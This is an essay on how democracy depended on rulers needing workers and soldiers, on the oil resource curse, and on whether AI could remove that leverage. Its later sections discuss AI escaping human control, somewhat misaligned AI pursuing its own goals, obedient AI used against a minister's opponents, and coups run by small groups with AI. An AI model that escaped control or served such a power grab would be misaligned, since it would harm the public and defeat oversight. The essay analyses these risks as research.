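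In 1841 fewer than 5 percent of male workers in England had jobs that strictly required literacy, and the government spent little on schools. Industrialists began to worry when foreign competitors caught up. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, Britain led in only 10 of the 90 classes of manufactures, and observers blamed its lack of technical education. The Education Act of 1870 made the government responsible for providing elementary schools everywhere. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900.

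Galor and Moav say that workers could not have forced education reform through, because they did not become the majority of voters in all the urban counties until 1884. Acemoglu and Robinson, however, say that working-class voters were already the majority in every urban constituency after the 1867 Act, three years before the first big education law in 1870. They may be using different boundaries for urban areas. Either way, about a million people had recently gained the vote by 1870, and the timing does not rule out that politicians had these new voters in mind.

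The more formal test is also open to doubt. Galor and Moav looked at how members of Parliament voted on a 1902 law that created state secondary schools. Members from counties with more skilled industry were more likely to support it. But voting mostly followed party lines, with Conservatives in favor by 155 to 3 and Liberals against by 98 to 19. Many religious dissenters opposed the law because it gave the Church of England a role in schools. After Galor and Moav control for party and religion, the effect of skilled industry is less than half as large and only weakly significant. They argue that party itself partly reflects local industry. That is reasonable, but the influence of industry is hard to separate from everything else that made a county Conservative.

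The evidence from employers' statements is stronger, and it suggests that being useful as workers can bring people real benefits. Being useful did not necessarily bring them the vote, however. Prussia made schooling compulsory in the eighteenth century, before it had much industry, and expanded technical education in the nineteenth, while its rulers kept control of the government. Galor and Moav offer two guesses about how education and the vote were connected. Industrialists may have wanted workers' votes to help them defeat landlords who opposed paying for schools, or education may have made it harder to justify denying people a vote.

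### Soldiers and the vote

Governments needed ordinary people as soldiers as well as workers. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research suggesting that rulers gave political rights to men they wanted to fight for them, and that most European countries passed universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. The reasoning is similar to Acemoglu and Robinson's. A government that asks someone to risk his life wants to promise a reward after the war, and the vote makes the promise easier to believe. Big wars also require high taxes, which gives taxpayers bargaining power.

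The timing of democratic reform has other explanations. Britain gave the vote to all men in 1918, after millions of them had served in the war, but Germany became a democracy after its army collapsed and its old rulers could no longer resist. Sweden, which did not fight in the First World War, moved to full parliamentary democracy in 1918 amid an economic crisis, mass protests and fear that the revolutions in Russia and Germany would spread. Rulers could also get soldiers by conscription and punishment, much as eastern European lords got field workers. Tsarist Russia and the Soviet Union raised enormous armies this way without offering free elections.

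Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned about 15 guns for every 100 people and still needed NATO air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi. Gun ownership is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson's argument, though, because strikes and crowds can threaten a government without many guns, and conscripts may refuse orders to fire on a crowd.

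### Why the kind of factory might have mattered

British factories needed huge numbers of workers in 1840, when almost none of them could vote. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix, 2023), the political scientist Carles Boix argues that this was because nineteenth-century machinery replaced skilled craftsmen with unskilled labor. In American manufacturing, the proportion of skilled workers fell from 39 percent in 1850 to 23 percent in 1910. Wages were low, profits were high, and the rich expected poor voters to take their property, so they would accept only voters who were comfortably off.

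In the twentieth century, as electric motors and the assembly line spread, factories began to need people who could read operating instructions and repair machines, and large companies needed office staff. In American iron and steel, the proportion of common laborers fell by half between 1910 and 1931. Average pay in the car industry rose from $594 a year in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924. As wages rose and became more equal, voters had less reason to demand drastic redistribution and the rich had less reason to fear elections. Boix adds that losing part of their income hurts people less when they are already rich, so growth made the wealthy more willing to risk losing an election.

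Boix checked this against data on incomes, inequality and governments between 1900 and 2017. Richer and more equal countries were more often democracies, even after he allowed for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes over time. Democracies may also reduce inequality or grow faster, so the pattern doesn't establish which came first. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy has no uniform effect on inequality, which makes it less likely that the pattern arises because democracies reduce inequality.

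Boix disagrees with Acemoglu and Robinson about how inequality affects the extension of the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's commitment model, inequality makes revolt more attractive to the poor and so helps them win the vote, while in Boix's account it makes the rich more determined to refuse. British history partly supports both. Estimated income inequality peaked around 1871, between the reforms of 1867 and 1884, as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect. But full male suffrage came only in 1918, after inequality had fallen, which fits Boix's account.

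Technology also cannot explain why democracy collapsed in so many places between the wars. Boix counts 28 countries with competitive elections and votes for all men after the First World War, and 13 in 1940. Germany had some of the most advanced factories in the world when Hitler took power. Boix acknowledges that western Europe's industrial structure in the late 1940s was not very different from that of the 1920s, and he partly credits agreements between employers and unions for the region's later stability. Technology may have made these agreements easier to reach without causing them.

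### What if the causes disappeared?

Some form of dictatorship was the normal government for about five thousand years, with partial exceptions such as some ancient Greek cities. Democracy has been common for less than two hundred years. If it spread because industrial elites had less to fear from giving people the vote and more to fear from denying it, automation could reverse both changes.

Voters threatened industrial owners less than landowners, because a large estate is easy to divide into small farms, while a car factory is worth little in pieces and its owner can build the next one abroad. Unrest could hurt industrial owners more, since a strike at one supplier can stop production in many other factories. Under full automation, strikes would not stop production. Most people might live on government payments, so every election would be largely about how much to take from the owners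 of machines. Those owners would have no economic reason to want a healthy or educated population, and if machines could also fight and police the streets, the owners would have little reason to fear a revolt.

Von Knebel makes a similar argument and adds that democracies lasted partly because they outperformed dictatorships. One study found that income per person rose by about 20 percent after countries became democracies. Democracies have also tended to win their wars, perhaps because they choose them more carefully. If some of that advantage comes from educated workers and willing soldiers, AI could erode it.

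The long record of dictatorship is, by itself, a weak guide to whether democracy will last. Some trends reversed after a few centuries, as witch-hunting did in Europe, while others, such as the rise of the state, never have. The claim about causes is more useful, but it assumes that whatever created democracy also sustains it. The two could differ, because a law giving people the vote is harder to repeal than to block. Once people can vote, they can punish politicians who try to repeal it, and they have parties and courts to defend them.

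So far, rich democracies have rarely collapsed. *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021) reports that 75 percent of the richest fifth of countries were democracies in the postwar period, compared with 9 percent of the poorest two fifths. Boix expects AI to cause more political conflict in rich democracies but thinks elections would push their governments to respond. He is more worried about middle-income countries, which could lose their factories if robots removed the advantage of cheap labor, and where democratic institutions are often weaker. His optimism is based on countries that were rich and needed their workers. Most of the rich dictatorships in his data are oil exporters, whose governments can raise money without much help from the population.

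### Cases that do not fit

Many countries have industrialized under dictatorships. South Korea and Taiwan did so for decades without free elections, using low-paid and increasingly educated workers. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this to early land reform. South Korea redistributed half its farmland in 1949 and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, when their rulers feared communism. This left their citizens fairly equal, with less reason to revolt. Both countries became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s, so a defender of the economic theory could say that democracy only took longer than expected. The Soviet Union is a harder case, because its government needed workers as much as any government ever has but kept them from striking or choosing their rulers for about seventy years.

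Democracy has also appeared in places with little industry. A few American states and Swiss cantons were the first to let all men vote in reasonably competitive elections, before 1848. France followed in 1848, when most of its people lived in the countryside. Restrictions in 1850 took the vote away from 2.8 million men, and a coup ended the experiment in 1851. India has held elections since independence, when most of its people were poor farmers. These examples show that a country does not need factory workers to become a democracy. France's case also shows that the vote is a less secure promise than Acemoglu and Robinson assume, since in their model nobody can take it back.

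Bargaining power does not easily explain why women won the vote. Women had worked in British cotton mills for more than a century without getting it, and most of their work at home was unpaid. British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but they never threatened to overthrow the government. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the reforms of 1918 and 1928 mostly to changing attitudes. They add that women's votes had little effect on redistribution between rich and poor, so the elite had less to lose by agreeing. The example is therefore limited evidence that values alone would protect people whose labor is no longer needed, because supporting them would require the owners of machines to give up a great deal.

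Ideas must have had some influence, because people risked their lives for them. Acemoglu and Robinson object that Rousseau's and Paine's writings were well known across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden became democracies several decades after France. This is a good argument against ideas as the only cause, but it is less convincing against ideas working together with unrest, since rioters who had read Paine knew what to ask for.

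Changes in the late twentieth century also came in waves. Southern European dictatorships fell in the 1970s, most Latin American ones in the 1980s, and the communist governments of eastern Europe within a couple of years of each other around 1990. People copied their neighbors, and the Soviet Union stopped sending tanks to protect communist governments. Workers did not suddenly become more useful in all these places. Polish workers already had leverage and had been striking against their government since the 1950s, but by 1989 their rulers could no longer count on the Soviet army to defeat the strikers.

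## What happens when rulers do not need their people's labor?

The rich oil dictatorships in Boix's data are the nearest existing case of rulers who can do without most people's work. Pumping oil takes few workers, companies can hire many of them from abroad, and the government can sell the oil to foreigners. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives largely on such income. A rent is what an owner earns from something scarce, beyond the cost of producing it. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, notes that oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Oman and four other Arab states.

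Oil money seems to help dictators stay in power, though researchers disagree about how much. The evidence that it makes them neglect their people is weaker, because some oil-rich rulers have spent heavily on schools and hospitals.

### What oil money does to politics

A government that depends on taxes has to get people to pay them. Many historians think parliaments in England and France gained influence because kings needed money. A government with enough oil can tax lightly or not at all, so its citizens have less to bargain over. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to local merchants, whose money they had relied on before. John Waterbury, who studies the Middle East, doubts that taxes matter this much there. He argues that heavy taxes in the region often caused revolts but did not lead to demands for democracy.

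Ross describes other ways oil could protect a dictatorship. Rulers can buy support with public jobs and subsidies, and they can keep businesses and civic groups dependent on government money so that no independent organization becomes strong enough to oppose them. They can also pay for a larger army and secret police. A country can also get rich from oil without most of its people acquiring the education and specialized jobs that gave industrial workers bargaining power. Full automation could have a similar effect by making a country richer while its people's skills lost their value.

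### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross tested the idea on 2,183 yearly observations from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most democratic, and measured how well a country's exports of oil and other minerals, as a share of its economy, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, religion, membership in the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the country's earlier score and worldwide changes over time.

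Ross estimates that relying on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did in 1995 lowers a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points, and that relying equally heavily on other minerals lowers it by 2.1 points. The estimated effects of exporting food and other farm products were slightly positive. Ross points out that farming employs many more people and brings governments less money. The results are consistent with rulers making concessions to people whose work they need, but they cannot separate the effect of jobs from the effect of government revenue.

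Oil also did more damage in poor countries. Ross considers a country of 20 million people that discovers a field worth $10 billion a year in exports. The country loses 0.93 points in five years if income per person was $800 before the discovery, but 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Some of this could reflect history that has nothing to do with oil. The Arabian Peninsula has much oil and many monarchies, and when Ross allowed for the region's other differences, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 percent, though it remained statistically significant. His explanations also account for only part of the pattern. Accounting for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent, and accounting for military spending reduced it by 6 percent. In a footnote, Ross reports that oil had no significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time.

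The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used comparisons of this kind in their 2011 challenge to the idea of a resource curse. With data going back to 1800, they examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Only eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose. In 19 countries democracy and resource income rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. They also found no sign of a curse in broader tests on as many as 163 countries.

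Andersen and Ross (2014) reexamined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and agreed with Haber and Menaldo about the years before the late 1970s. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, so most of the two centuries in the data offer little evidence about oil. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalized the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

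Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of the others. The oil producers also became somewhat more democratic, so Haber and Menaldo saw little sign of harm when they looked at those countries alone. But oil may still have kept them from becoming as democratic as they otherwise would have. Andersen and Ross argue that the fair comparison is with countries that had no oil, many of which were becoming much more democratic at the time.

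The size of the effect is uncertain and depends heavily on the assumed start date. If the effect began in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person, a typical difference between countries, lowers a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it began in 1984, the same income lowers the score by 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross think their estimates are too low because they include democracies, which oil does not seem to harm. But they calculate that oil explains only about 3 percent of the variation in democracy within oil-rich countries after 1984, and they acknowledge that they cannot prove that nationalization caused the change.

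A later reanalysis by the political scientist Lall, which estimated missing data instead of leaving out incomplete observations, supported Andersen and Ross. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross reviewed the wider research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes dictatorships last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Smith and Waldner, however, suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse may exist only in certain times and places. The United States and Canada industrialized partly on resource income and remained democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

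Most of these findings fit the narrower claim that oil money helps a dictator who controls it stay in power but does not usually turn a democracy into a dictatorship. Venezuela is a reason not to rely on the second half, because its democracy later collapsed while the government still depended on oil money.

### Five countries with resource money

The studies of democracy reveal little about how people live. Individual countries are more informative, although five are too few to establish a general rule. The export figures in the table come from Ross and are mostly for 1995.

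| Country | Resource exports as a share of the economy | Government when the money arrived | Political record since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 13% (fuel) | Established democracy | Free elections |
| Botswana | 35% (minerals) | Newly independent democracy | Regular elections; first change of ruling party in 2024 |
| Kuwait | 46% (fuel) | Ruling family that relied on merchants | Elected parliament that emirs have repeatedly suspended |
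| Oman | 38% (fuel) | Sultan facing a revolt | Absolute monarchy |
| Equatorial Guinea | no figure | Dictatorship | Dictatorship |

When companies found oil in Norway in 1969, the country had been a stable democracy since 1905. According to the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, it also already had an honest civil service, working courts and newspapers that scrutinized the government. Its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person. Spending 3 percent of that a year would give each Norwegian about $9,000. But Norway's government gets only about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, compared with about 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and it still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well, but not that a democracy could do so if nearly all its income came from the windfall.

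Botswana is a better test of that. It became independent in 1966 as one of the poorest countries in the world, and prospectors found diamonds the following year. The government secured a half share of the main mining company and spent much of the money on roads, schools and clinics. When the party that had governed since independence lost the 2024 election, it handed over power. Scholars often credit Botswana's success to its older tradition of public assemblies, where chiefs had to listen to criticism. But the country has high unemployment and one of the world's most unequal income distributions, so mineral wealth did not make up for the lack of jobs.

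In Kuwait, citizens receive free health care and schooling, and most of those with jobs work for the government. But their political power is limited. In 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make the sharpest comparison. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had been desperately poor under autocrats who came to power in the 1970s. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog report that deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa, while the president's small circle kept most of the money.

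### What separates them

Institutions that existed before the money arrived explain well why Norway's people benefited from it, and fairly well why Botswana's did. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, a 2025 paper on AI policy, makes the related point that Norway, Singapore and Abu Dhabi turned concentrated income into public investments because their governments could manage them. But Oman's people also benefited from oil, even though the country had hardly any schools in 1970, let alone a strong civil service or elections.

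The same income provides more per person in a smaller population. Nigeria and Kuwait both exported fuel worth about 45 percent of their economies in the 1990s, but Nigeria had around a hundred million people and Kuwait had fewer than two million. Of the two governments, only Kuwait's could afford to make every citizen comfortable. But a small population does not guarantee generosity. Equatorial Guinea's rulers were less generous than Oman's, even though they had fewer people to provide for.

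Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear losing power to a popular revolt. Rebels in Dhofar, in southern Oman, fought the sultan from the mid-1960s until the mid-1970s, and he responded with development spending as well as force. This is close to the commitment model, in which the rich offer transfers to prevent a revolution. Foreign protectors can reduce the pressure by supplying soldiers a ruler would otherwise have to find at home. British officers and Iranian troops helped the sultan of Oman, and Moroccan guards protected the president of Equatorial Guinea. Both men had such help, so it cannot explain why only the sultan built a welfare state.

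Gulf monarchies also need foreign workers. About two thirds of Kuwait's residents are foreigners, who cannot vote and whom the government can deport if they cause trouble. According to *Toward an Alternative Explanation for the Resource Curse*, this labor makes it easier for rulers to appease citizens with money instead of political rights, and countries with more immigration are less likely to become democratic. Kuwait's economy depends heavily on labor, but this gives citizens little leverage because foreigners do most of the work. AI systems could fill the role of Kuwait's foreign workers, while everyone else lived as Kuwaiti citizens do now, in comfort that would last only as long as the rulers chose to pay for it.

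### The intelligence curse

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect something worse. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money as taxpayers, workers and customers, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. Once AI can do people's work, the money will come from AI instead. Governments will then have no financial reason to pay for schools or a welfare state, and companies will have no reason to hire. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the resource curse.

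Suppose schooling a child costs 10 and raises the value of her later work by 40. A government that takes 30 percent in tax gets 12 back, so even a ruler who cares only about money would pay for the school. If AI can do the same work for almost nothing, schooling her brings in almost no extra tax, and the same ruler would not pay for it.

Fear of revolt can still lead a ruler to pay for the school. Suppose staying in power is worth 2,000 to him for each child, and neglecting people raises his chance of being overthrown by one percentage point. His expected loss from neglect is then 20 per child, and he pays for the school. This would explain Oman. AI could strengthen his reason to spend by making power more valuable. But if it doubles that value to 4,000 while armed drones and automated surveillance cut the added risk to a tenth of a percentage point, his expected loss falls to 4 and he closes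 the school.

The oil evidence supports part of this argument, since it suggests that income from something other than people's work can make dictatorships last longer. But Ross separates the claim that oil hinders democracy from the claim that it makes governments do less for economic development, and he tested only the first. One of his explanations is that oil rulers spend more on their people to keep them quiet. Drago and Laine acknowledge that researchers predict both neglect and higher spending, and that Oman did well, but they think neglect is more likely. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, goes further and asserts that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's child mortality figures.

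Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and they expect the intelligence curse to take hold as that figure approaches the share that oil provides in rentier states. By this measure Norway, at about 30 percent, should already be in some trouble, but it is not. Revenue shares are probably a better sign of danger in countries where people cannot vote.

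### Would AI be worse than oil?

Oil rulers still depend on other people in ways that AI could end. They need engineers to run the wells, officials to collect the money and soldiers to guard it, and any of these people can refuse. Saudi Arabia's rulers also need foreign customers. They expect demand for oil to fall eventually, so they have a reason to develop other industries and educate their people. Drago and Laine expect AI to keep improving and never run out, so a government living on it would have less reason to prepare for a future without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises similar concerns about taxes, security forces and courts.

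The better protection for rich democracies is that their people already have things to lose, such as schools. A ruler who closes a school that people use faces more resistance than one who never builds a school. In Ross's estimates, new oil barely affected countries that were already fairly rich, but those countries still needed their workers.

AI would also raise output throughout the economy, whereas oil mostly adds income in one industry and can hurt others by driving up costs. If full automation made output a hundred times larger, giving everyone a good living would take a tiny part of it, and a few rulers who were generous or worried about unrest might be enough to make that happen. Equatorial Guinea gives reason for doubt, because its government could have cut child deaths much faster at little cost to the president's circle but did not.

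Competition among AI companies could weaken the comparison with oil. An oil field remains valuable even if its owner does nothing to improve it, but an AI company loses customers if rivals offer a better or cheaper model. AI prices have been falling fast, so the profits from any one model may not last. If competition kept prices close to costs, nobody would collect a large rent, and the benefits would go to buyers.

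That would weaken the analogy without giving people back their leverage, because businesses still would not need their work. It could also leave governments short of money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models Britain after automation, finds that competition among AI suppliers reduces the income flowing to foreign owners but leaves nothing to tax. If suppliers do earn large profits, an ordinary corporate tax would collect almost none of that money, because British companies could deduct their AI fees. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that AI may eventually erode the two main things that modern governments tax, people's earnings and their spending.

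Who receives the income may therefore matter as much as how large it is. Andersen and Ross found no clear harm from oil while foreign companies kept much of the profit, but strong effects once governments controlled it. A government that owned the leading AI systems would be more like an oil state after nationalization. If private companies owned them, the government would have to bargain with them for revenue, much as Kuwait's rulers once did with merchants, and the companies would have the political influence that taxpayers have now.

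### The critics and the authors' answers

In an online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one critic rejected the usual account of the resource curse, arguing that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that good institutions made the difference. The objection to that pair is fair, because Congo went through colonial rule, dictatorship and civil war, and the $24 trillion in minerals that Drago and Laine attribute to it is still in the ground, so no government has had that money to spend. A better pair, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, still suggests that the same income can lead to very different results.

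The reply drew on research into how revenue shapes governments. In nineteenth-century Peru, for example, income from guano sold abroad as fertilizer let the government abolish a tax on its people and put off building an effective administration. The reply also quoted the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argues that oil states come to resemble one another because they depend on the same source of money. Karl makes an exception for countries that built strong states before the money arrived. That exception weakens the case for expecting an intelligence curse in today's established democracies, but only partly, because Karl was writing about countries that still needed workers.

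The same critic thought that AI able to do every job could also build weapons and escape human control, so people would have much worse problems than unemployment. The authors accept that this danger is real, but answer that even if people keep control of AI, a few of them might use it to seize power, or warring governments might stop caring what happened to civilians.

Another commenter argued that economic pressure is weak and slow, and that AI-assisted coups, propaganda and lobbying are more likely to take power away from the public. Drago and Laine replied that coups and lobbying become easier once people no longer matter economically. They also argued that the pressure could act quickly. Competition between countries would eliminate less efficient arrangements sooner if technology changed faster, a war or other crisis could force many changes at once, and leaders who foresaw these changes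 would act before competition forced them to. Elsewhere in the essays, Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions are very slow to change and that incentives do not determine the outcome.

Oil gives a rough idea of how quickly politics might change. Most of the nationalizations came between 1973 and 1976, and the gap in democracy between countries with and without oil opened around 1980. In Andersen and Ross's estimates, the harm over five years is almost five times as large as the harm over one year. The change in who received the oil money seems to have taken roughly five to ten years to affect politics, and most of these governments were already dictatorships. Established democracies might take longer to change, which would give voters more time to respond.

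## Would arrangements that keep AI serving the public last without labor's leverage?

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and governments have begun to pass laws about the most powerful models. Alignment arrangements are the laws, company policies, ownership structures and agreements meant to keep AI systems acting for the public. Like the promises nineteenth-century elites made to rioters, these arrangements have a commitment problem, because the people who make them may later be free to break them.

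An arrangement can fail because an AI system does not do what the people controlling it intend, which is the problem most AI alignment research tries to solve. It can also fail when the system does what they intend but they no longer answer to the public, and more obedient AI can make this political problem worse. Suppose a tax office uses AI to decide whom to audit, and a minister tells it to pick his opponents. An unreliable system might audit the wrong people, but an obedient one would audit every opponent and, unlike a human clerk, might never leak the order to a newspaper.

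*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) illustrates the difference with an episode of an animated series in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States. Most viewers would see the yogurt as AI escaping human control. Carvalho thinks it could also stand for the people who end up controlling AI, and he asks who will control them.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over their institutions without any AI system or dictator seizing power. It starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures today produce, on the whole, what people want. The argument requires only that things could get worse, not that these institutions are just, so a reader who thinks governments mostly serve the rich can still follow it.

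People steer institutions explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also tend to serve people because they depend on people's work and cooperation, a tendency called implicit alignment. For example, a ruler might pay for a school only because he can tax its pupils' later earnings. Nobody has seen a modern economy without this dependence, so it is hard to know how much it matters.

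Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI replaces human labor, people's votes and purchases will also lose influence. A court ruling takes effect because clerks, police and prison staff act on it, and an election removes a government because officials stop obeying the losers. If AI systems do those jobs, whether a ruling or election result takes effect depends on whoever instructs the systems. People whose pay has collapsed also have little to spend, and so little to withhold in a boycott.

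AI could also follow bad incentives more efficiently than people do. When a company earns more by keeping teenagers awake and scrolling, its employees may feel uneasy, and some quit or complain. AI workers might not. Problems in one institution can then spread to others, since companies can spend their profits on lobbying, which changes the rules that determine profits. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if all institutions drifted away from what people want, people could lose all influence over their future, which the researchers consider an existential catastrophe.

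They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer reliably meet their own needs. Suppose an economy produces 100 and households buy 70 of it. If output grows to 10,000 and households' spending to 700, households are ten times richer but relatively disempowered, because their spending directs only 7 percent of the economy. The rest goes to data centers, weapons or whatever else the other buyers want. If those buyers then bid up the prices of food, land and energy twentyfold, the households' 700 buys only half as much of them as their 70 used to, and the disempowerment may become absolute.

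### Who would the other buyers be?

Davidson, who estimated the chance of explosive growth, doubts that humanity as a whole would lose power in this way, though he expects wealth to become highly concentrated among people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he accepts that people would no longer earn wages but points out that somebody would still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to their human owners. If they do earn wages, competition among copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

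Davidson makes a similar argument about governments. A few dozen people would control the leading AI companies and the two dominant countries, the United States and China. If their AI systems were truthful, these people would learn in advance that competition was about to cost them their power, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

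He also sketches a version of gradual disempowerment that he found more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 leading companies and several rival blocs compete, and those that let AI systems pursue their own goals some of the time gain an advantage. People come to approve of arrangements that make them money, and they prefer AI products that play down the risks. Those who object are left with a shrinking share of the economy. This version requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. Davidson doubts this would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime.

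Davidson seems right that Kulveit and colleagues do not explain why AI systems would come to own things. But this is little comfort to most people, because a person whose vote and pay no longer count has lost the same influence whether it has gone to 500 shareholders or to AI systems. The main difference is that shareholders also need clean air and food, so they have some reason to keep the planet habitable.

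### Two warnings about concentrated power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns about such owners. He argues that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole. If people lose that economic leverage, he writes, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working." Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

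Amodei describes a small group rich enough to control government policy through influence rather than force. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of American output in the Gilded Age, which would be about $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote, and Amodei expects AI to create fortunes of several trillion. He thinks the problem may have begun, because data centers now account for a substantial part of American growth, technology companies are reluctant to criticize the government, and the government supports extreme opposition to AI regulation.

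Amodei shares Anthropic's commercial interest in such predictions, but he is also arguing for higher taxes on people like himself. He tells billionaires to support well-designed taxes because otherwise they will get bad ones "designed by a mob." That is a good reason for billionaires to give way now, while the public can still win elections or cause trouble, but they would have little reason to after the loss of leverage that he fears.

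Carvalho explains how economic power could become political power. Suppose a firm pays its accountants 100 a year and replaces them with AI that costs 30. Once the accountants have found other work and the firm has rebuilt its systems around the AI, the supplier can raise its price to nearly 100 without making the firm want to switch back. An AI company could also refuse to serve a firm, or a whole country, that displeased it. Carvalho compares this to launching a national strike. The power to stop production by withholding work would pass from workers to the owners of AI.

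This depends on a few companies controlling the best models and acting together. Carvalho accepts that cheap AI would weaken them, which he thought more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong low-cost model in January 2025. The fast fall in AI prices since then supports that view. But he thinks even cheap AI would end the mutual dependence between rich and poor. A feudal lord needed peasants, a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and his obligations to them limited what he could do. A rich family with robots could grow its own food and make its own clothes. It would hire nobody and sell nothing, so the government would have no wages, profits or sales to tax.

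Carvalho calls his worst case, in which most of humanity sinks into poverty or dies, a tail risk. It requires a long series of steps, and most of his evidence concerns the early ones. Some of the most direct evidence he cites is about repression. Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that it helped suppress further unrest.

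### Taking power with fewer helpers

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. Some of those supporters can refuse orders. The coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that traditional coups need many conspirators, whereas a small group with highly advanced AI could carry one out.

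Suppose each person who knows about a planned coup has a 1 percent chance of giving it away. If 1,000 people know, the chance that it stays secret is about 1 in 23,000. If 100 know, it is 37 percent, and if 5 know, it is 95 percent. Real conspirators watch and frighten one another, so their decisions are not independent, but under almost any assumption a coup that needs fewer people is much more likely to stay secret.

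Amodei worries that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation, leaving too few "fingers on the button." He wants branches of government other than the executive to help oversee such weapons. He considers the Chinese government the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. Companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, which makes it difficult for them to seize power openly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a slower route, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical operations and loses control without anyone planning a coup.

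*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that AI will leave authoritarian governments less secure in the long run. Autonomous AI systems might break a regime's laws or work against it, and automation would leave many citizens out of work and angry. But the first threat depends on AI escaping its controllers, which would be dangerous for everyone else too. Angry citizens would matter much less once machines did the work of police and soldiers, unless the machines' makers had trained them to refuse.

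### A company's published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe how each company wants its AI to behave. Each company's managers can rewrite its document, and a government or a large investor can press them to. They might rewrite it to win a military contract, hold users' attention longer or keep up with a less careful rival.

Employees are one of the main obstacles to abandoning these arrangements. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against work on a Pentagon drone program and got the company to publish principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Google dropped that commitment in February 2025, when it still needed many programmers, so the employees' leverage was not enough to make the rule last.

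In a made-up example, breaking a rule would earn a company $2 billion a year, but 200 researchers, each worth $15 million a year to the company, would resign. Losing them would cost $3 billion a year, more than the company would gain, so it follows the rule. If AI could do the researchers' work, their resignations would cost almost nothing, and any penalty large enough to deter the company would have to come from customers, courts and bad publicity.

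Customers would probably continue to protect only some of AI companies' rules. Businesses do not want the AI systems they buy to lie to their users, so an AI company that dropped its rule against this would lose sales. But a rule against helping governments spy on their citizens protects people other than the customer, and the customer may be the one asking the company to break it. Rules of this second kind would have the least support after full automation.

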